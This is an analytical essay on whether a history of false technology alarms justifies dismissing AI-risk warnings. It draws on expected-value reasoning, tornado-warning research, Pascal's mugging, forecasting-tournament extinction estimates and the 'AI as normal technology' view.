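Someone who follows this rule will waste their money 49 times out of 50, but on average they will still come out slightly ahead. If they respond to 50 such warnings, each time with a measure that costs 0.9 per cent of the loss, they will spend 45 per cent of one loss and save an average of 50 per cent of one.

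The rule also gives the break-even record for a particular measure. If the measure costs 0.1 per cent of the loss and would prevent half of it, people should skip it only if fewer than 1 warning in 500 is true. None of the counts of technology warnings shows a record nearly that poor. Even on the reading least favourable to the warnings, 63 per cent of Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases were false alarms, though few of those cases resemble AI.

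Arguments about AI risk often leave out the second term, the share of the harm that a measure would prevent. A law that would prevent no harm is not worth passing, however likely the danger, so its supporters have to show both that the risk is real and that the law would reduce it. The same estimate of the danger can also justify one measure and not another. Someone might reasonably support funding safety tests but oppose a worldwide halt to AI development.

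### Tornado warnings

Americans rely on tornado warnings even though most are false alarms. The National Weather Service issues about 2,900 of them a year, according to NOAA's *Severe weather warnings for tornadoes*. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) cites an estimate that about three-quarters are false alarms. The service aims for no more than 71 per cent, a target it met in nine of the 12 years to 2022, according to *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration’s National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025).

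Sheltering is still sensible, because it usually takes about half an hour and a tornado can kill. (The chance that a tornado will hit any particular house is far below one in four, since its path covers only a small part of the area under warning.) There is also evidence that warnings save lives. *The Relationship between Tornadic and Nontornadic Convective Wind Fatalities and Warnings* (Black and Ashley, 2011) describes a study of the radar network that the service installed in the 1990s. The share of tornadoes with a warning rose from 35 to 60 per cent, and expected deaths fell by 45 per cent.

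But false alarms can lead to deaths too. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas where different shares of warnings were false alarms. It found that where the share was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12 to 29 per cent more people and injured 14 to 32 per cent more, other things being equal. The obvious explanation is that people stop taking shelter after many false alarms, but Black and Ashley point out that Simmons and Sutter had no direct evidence that people trusted the warnings less.

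Surveys have produced conflicting results. Lim and colleagues surveyed about 4,000 people in the southeastern states in 2016 and found that the actual share of false alarms in a person's county did not predict whether they took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act. An earlier national survey by Joseph Trainor and colleagues found that the actual share did affect behaviour. These results make the size of the effect on deaths less certain, but they don't overturn the finding, because what people tell a survey may differ from what they do when the siren sounds.

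The Weather Service has tried issuing fewer false alarms. After a tornado killed more than 150 people in Joplin, Missouri, in May 2011, the service found that frequent sirens had left many residents "desensitized or complacent", according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Forecasters then seem to have waited for stronger evidence before issuing warnings. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, found that the share of tornadoes warned of in advance fell from 70 per cent in 2011 to 50 per cent in 2016. Most of the additional tornadoes missed were weak.

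Brooks and Correia distinguished a forecaster's skill from how much evidence the forecaster requires before issuing a warning. Better radar can reduce both false alarms and missed tornadoes, but a forecaster who demands more evidence from the same radar will give fewer false alarms and miss more tornadoes. They calculated that, at the National Weather Service's level of skill, cutting the share of warnings that are false alarms by one percentage point would lower the share of tornadoes detected by about two points. They thought the right threshold should depend on how much harm each kind of error does, but knew of no attempt to estimate that harm.

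Critics who want fewer false alarms about AI face the same trade-off. Unless researchers get better at telling real dangers from imaginary ones, reducing false alarms will mean missing more real dangers. But the record of tornado warnings can't show how often warnings about AI will be right. More than a thousand tornadoes strike the United States in a typical year, so forecasters can check their warnings and improve. Spending half an hour in a basement is also much less disruptive than halting an industry.

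### A rule that is right 99.9 per cent of the time

To illustrate what he calls heuristics that almost always work, Scott Alexander describes a security guard at a pillow shop that hardly anyone wants to rob. Every noise the guard hears turns out to be the wind, so he eventually stops getting up to look. He is right 99.9 per cent of the time, but the shop could replace him with a rock with "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" written on it.

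A hypothetical example shows what is wrong with his rule. Suppose the guard hears 1,000 noises, one of them made by a robber who would steal $20,000 worth of stock, and each check takes a dollar's worth of his time. Checking every noise costs $1,000 and saves $20,000, although he finds nothing 999 times. If he assumes every noise is harmless, he is right 999 times, but the shop loses $19,000 more than if he had checked them all.

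In another of Alexander's stories, a volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Some of the queen's advisers study the lava and occasionally raise a false alarm, for which she punishes them. Others secretly ignore the evidence and always say the volcano is not erupting, and she promotes them. An adviser who does this has a 95 per cent chance of making no mistakes in a 50-year career. After 500 years nobody at court can read the signs any more, and then the volcano erupts.

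Alexander also points out that agreement among such experts adds no evidence. If ten columnists dismiss AI risk because past panics proved unfounded, a reader should be no more confident after reading all ten than after reading the first, because they all make the same argument.

The stories don't show that people should believe alarms. A guard who called the police at every noise would be as useless as one who never got up. Alexander's guard can easily find out whether he is hearing a robber, and his mistake is to stop checking. Warnings about AI are harder to check, but people can still examine the reasons for a warning before deciding how much to spend on it.

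### What precaution costs

Sceptics can fairly reply that precautions can also harm people. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, more than 100,000 people left their homes. Japanese officials have attributed more than 2,000 deaths in the prefecture to the hardships that followed, including the evacuation, and one death to radiation. Some evacuation was surely right, but moving frail people out of hospitals and care homes was dangerous. The American government's swine flu vaccine in 1976 was another precaution that did harm.

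Delay can also kill people by keeping a useful technology from them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give the example of resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers. People who die because a safer car or a new medicine arrived late are hard to identify, so they are easily left out when the harms of a precaution are counted. Their deaths should be included, along with any loss of trust if the warning proves false.

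Some precautions aren't worth taking once their downsides are counted, but those downsides don't make the danger any less likely. They are also a reason to begin with measures that require few resources and are easy to reverse. For example, the physicists who feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the air could do the calculation first, without abandoning the bomb or ignoring the fear.

### Pascal's mugging

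Another objection is that the rule can justify almost anything if the possible loss is large enough. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky described a case he called Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness is reason enough to believe in God. A stranger threatens to use magical powers to kill a vast number of people unless the victim hands over five dollars. Suppose the victim thinks there is a one in a trillion trillion chance that the threat is real. If the stranger threatens a million trillion trillion people, the expected loss is a million lives, and the rule seems to recommend paying. Being more sceptical doesn't help the victim, because the stranger can always name a larger number.

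There is no generally accepted answer. One proposal is to ignore any risk whose probability is below some limit, but then a company could divide a 1 in 1,000 risk into a thousand risks of 1 in a million and ignore them all. Another is to cap how much any loss can count. A third is to believe a threat less the larger it is, so that someone making a threat gains nothing by naming more victims.

Sceptics are right to be suspicious when someone concedes that an AI catastrophe is extremely improbable but multiplies the tiny chance by trillions of people who might live in the future, because that argument has the same structure as the mugging. But a small probability alone doesn't make a warning a mugging. Aviation regulators expect manufacturers to show that the chance of a failure that would destroy an airliner is no more than about one in a billion per hour of flight. Engineers can support such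 figures by testing parts and studying past failures, whereas the stranger offers no evidence, not even that paying would make the victims safer.

The case for AI risk has more evidence behind it than the stranger's threat but much less than an engineer's estimate. A poor record of similar warnings is a good reason to ask for more evidence. Suppose a measure would prevent half the harm and cost 1 per cent of the loss, so it is worth taking only if the chance of harm is above 1 in 50. If 1 in 1,000 similar warnings has been true, justifying the measure takes evidence that is about 20 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. If 1 in 10,000 has been true, the evidence has to be about 200 times as likely. The record determines how much evidence to require, but people still have to examine the evidence to see whether it is strong enough.

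### The tournament's estimates of extinction

Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, also estimated the risk of catastrophe. The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. Its 2023 report gives these median estimates for the period up to 2100.

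| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

Neither group's figure for extinction amounts to dismissal. The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is about 1 in 260, and the experts' 3 per cent is about 1 in 33. With a world population of eight billion, a 0.38 per cent risk means an expected loss of about 30 million lives, not counting later generations. A measure that removed one-hundredth of that risk would save about 300,000 lives on average. Someone could accept the superforecasters' figure, think an AI catastrophe very unlikely, and still want governments to spend a lot on preventing one.

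The difference between the groups matters more for expensive measures. On the experts' figure, a measure that would halve the risk of extinction is worth taking if it costs less than 1.5 per cent of the loss from extinction. On the superforecasters' figure, the limit is 0.19 per cent. The cost of a long pause in AI development might fall between these limits, in which case the experts should support the pause and the superforecasters should oppose it.

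These estimates are not measurements, and the forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions doesn't show how accurate the estimates are. People also struggle to distinguish a 1 in 300 chance from a 1 in 30,000 chance when they have never seen the event happen. Someone who thinks the true figure is one in a million could be right, but they would need a reason specific to AI, because no record of past warnings is long enough or similar enough to the AI case to support a figure that low.

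### Scepticism that doesn't rest on old failures

Kapoor and colleagues offer reasons of that kind, though they don't put a number on the risk. They expect AI to improve quickly and transform society, but they think slow change in people and organisations will limit its effects more than gaps in its abilities will. For example, even if AI designs new drugs quickly, clinical trials still take years. This argument builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They compared AI to electricity and the internet and objected to treating it as something like a separate species.

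Their doubts about runaway progress also depend on evidence about AI. Many forecasts of sudden change assume that AI will soon automate AI research. Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously, but see a growing gap between tasks whose answers a computer can easily check and open-ended tasks such as research. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected them. They plan to repeat the test regularly with better models, and new results could change their view, whereas someone who relies on the history of coffee and bicycles has no comparable test to run.

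The argument is weakest on how far slow institutions would protect people. A hospital can decline to use an AI system, and a regulator can require a trial first. But an AI agent that breaks into computers can harm people who haven't adopted it, so slow adoption would hinder this kind of harm less than it would hinder most of AI's benefits.

Kapoor and colleagues still want several kinds of defence against the risks, and they call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected. The decision rule favours resilience because the same measure can help against several dangers. Better computer security, for instance, would be useful even if every future attacker were human. Halving the harm from three dangers, each with a 1 in 150 chance of happening, is worth as much as halving the harm from one equally bad danger with a 1 in 50 chance.
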